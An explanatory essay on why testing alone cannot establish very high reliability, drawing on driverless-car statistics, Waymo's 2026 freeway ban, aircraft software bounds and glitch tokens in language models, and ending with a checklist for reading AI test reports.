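In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/*n* bound, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400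 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish before release that the cars were safe enough.

Waymo's cars have now driven nearly that far without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays the company's estimate that they had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 actual crashes. If the human figures are right, chance alone would rarely move an estimate based on that many crashes outside 79 to 85 percent. The insurers' study found a similar reduction of 81 percent in its earlier and smaller sample. However, about half of human crashes are never reported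 to the police, which makes any such comparison difficult.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had happened before, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, and that safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year.

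The crash record and the fault can both be real. Waymo's safety pages compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets. If the 82 percent figure has the same scope, it excludes freeways. A count of injury crashes also excludes, on any road, a car that drives into a closure without injuring anyone.

The problem might not be visible even in a figure that covered every road. Suppose the cars met one closure per million miles, entered every one, and injured someone one time in 50. Over 271 million miles, this would add about five injury crashes and lower the reduction from 82 percent to 81.4 percent.

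The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes on the streets where they have driven most. It doesn't show that they can recognise a closed freeway. The closure incidents show a fault that can recur. The three cars probably made the same mistake because they ran the same software, so treating them as three independent failures would be misleading. We can't estimate how often the cars fail at closures without knowing how many they handled correctly. But because road workers may be inside the next closure, a regulator can reasonably restrict freeway driving without that number.

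The 271 million miles also don't settle the question about deaths, because they would meet Kalra and Paddock's standard only if no one had died and the cars and driving conditions had stayed the same throughout. The human death rate to compare against depends on the type of road. Waymo's research found that the fatal crash rate for human drivers was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, so a car has to meet a stricter standard on freeways to be safer than human drivers.

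### The limit on proving very high reliability

Civil aircraft have to meet much stricter standards than cars, with a usual target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

They then ask what a tester can conclude from *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no information about the system, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

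$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50 percent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 percent. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would need to have already observed a billion such hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. They also examined whether developers could avoid such tests by extrapolating from the rate at which they find and fix faults. For six experimental programs, finding the last fault that kept a program from meeting the target would have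 taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that other kinds of evidence help less than people expect. If all we know is that a company's last eight products met their reliability targets, the chance that the next one will is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent. That is far too low for a system whose failure would be catastrophic. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one alone, but they considered the gain modest.

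### Combining tests with other evidence

Other researchers have since calculated how much the additional evidence is worth. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from an assessor's confidence θ, before road testing, that a car meets a strict design goal ε. This confidence might come from simulation or from a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly. They then assume the worst about everything the assessor hasn't specified. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than *p* is essentially

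$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it.

| Evidence before road testing | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| None, in Kalra and Paddock's calculation | 275 million |
| 90 percent confidence that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10 percent confidence that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

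The saving comes mostly from the initial confidence. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47 percent chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so passing that test is weak evidence by itself. The case for the car therefore depends heavily on whether the initial 90 percent confidence is justified. With these assumptions, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is better than its design goal.

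The same approach can show how much evidence past driving provides after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim about another city. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the company needs about 170 million. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that 1,000 scenarios without a failure in winter could replace only about 120 in summer, even though their assessor was 90 percent sure that summer was no worse.

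Operating history can also build up in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that when regulators approve a new aircraft, they need confidence only in the first few months of flights by a small fleet. Those flights then provide evidence for the next period, when more aircraft are flying. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group first and expand its use as the evidence grows. This requires someone to notice failures while the model has few users, and each major update makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant.

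Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the main message of their earlier argument still held. They had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that scores the test is reliable. Similarly, if there is a 1 percent chance that an automated judge can't recognise a certain kind of failure in a language model, even a billion replies that the judge passes won't remove that doubt.

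Knowledge of the design can sometimes replace testing for rare inputs, as with GlitchPatch's guarantee for text that contains no repaired token. No comparable argument covers unfamiliar combinations or situations. One also can't assume that similar inputs produce similar results, since "fort awesome" and "fortawesome" do not.

### What glitch tokens show

People who study language models disagree about how much glitch tokens matter. Some consider them a curiosity and an ordinary software bug, because few users will ever type " SolidGoldMagikarp", the main cause is well understood, and developers can find and replace most bad tokens with little effort.

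Others think the important fact is that nobody predicted these failures. GPT-2's vocabulary had been public since 2019, and anyone who thought about how developers build vocabularies could have worked out that some entries would go untrained. Yet the discovery in 2023 was an accident. The failure seems obvious once people know the explanation, so they can easily overestimate how well they would anticipate the next one. This worries some AI safety researchers because a more capable system might behave just as unexpectedly when the consequences are serious.

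The first group can reply that people write about surprising failures but rarely about the many unusual inputs that models handle well, so a list of memorable cases can't show how common surprises are. Unforeseen failures have also been mostly harmless so far.

Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between these views:

- Developers and outside experts could write down, before a model's release, which kinds of failure they expect. A year later, they could count how many of the serious failures were on the list.
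- Companies could search their records for confirmed glitch tokens and publish how often users met them and what harm followed.
- Researchers could test whether a check designed for one kind of failure also catches later kinds.

The cases of 2026 support the second view on whether surprises can be foreseen, since the vocabulary checks inspired by glitch tokens would have missed both OpenAI's goblins and Claude Opus 5's replies to three dashes. These cases are much weaker evidence that the next surprise will be dangerous, since a stray mention of a goblin does little harm.

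### A checklist for reading a test report

1. Which result counted as a failure, and who or what judged it? Look for the judge's error rate, with missed failures and false alarms given separately.
2. Where did the inputs come from, and how closely do they match the intended use? For a language model, this includes the system prompt, the settings and the languages.
3. How many independent inputs did the testers use? Repeated replies to the same prompt may add little.
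4. How many failures did they find, and what is the upper limit on the failure rate?
5. How did each important group of inputs do, and how many cases did it contain? If the testers chose the groups after seeing the results, a striking difference may be luck.
6. Which inputs did the testers exclude? Refusals, crashed runs and unreadable tokens can matter as much as wrong answers.
7. Had the developers already used these inputs to train, select or repair the model? If so, look for results on a fresh sample.
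8. Did the testers use the same version that people will use, including its tokeniser, filters and other surrounding software?
9. Did anyone search directly for rare failures, for example by checking the whole vocabulary or varying the situation? A large random sample is a poor substitute.
10. How much of the claim depends on evidence other than the test, such as an earlier version's record? Ask who produced that evidence and whether it still applies.
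11. Could someone choose inputs deliberately to cause a failure? A low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection against an attacker.
12. Who will watch for failures after release, and what will make them restrict or withdraw the system?
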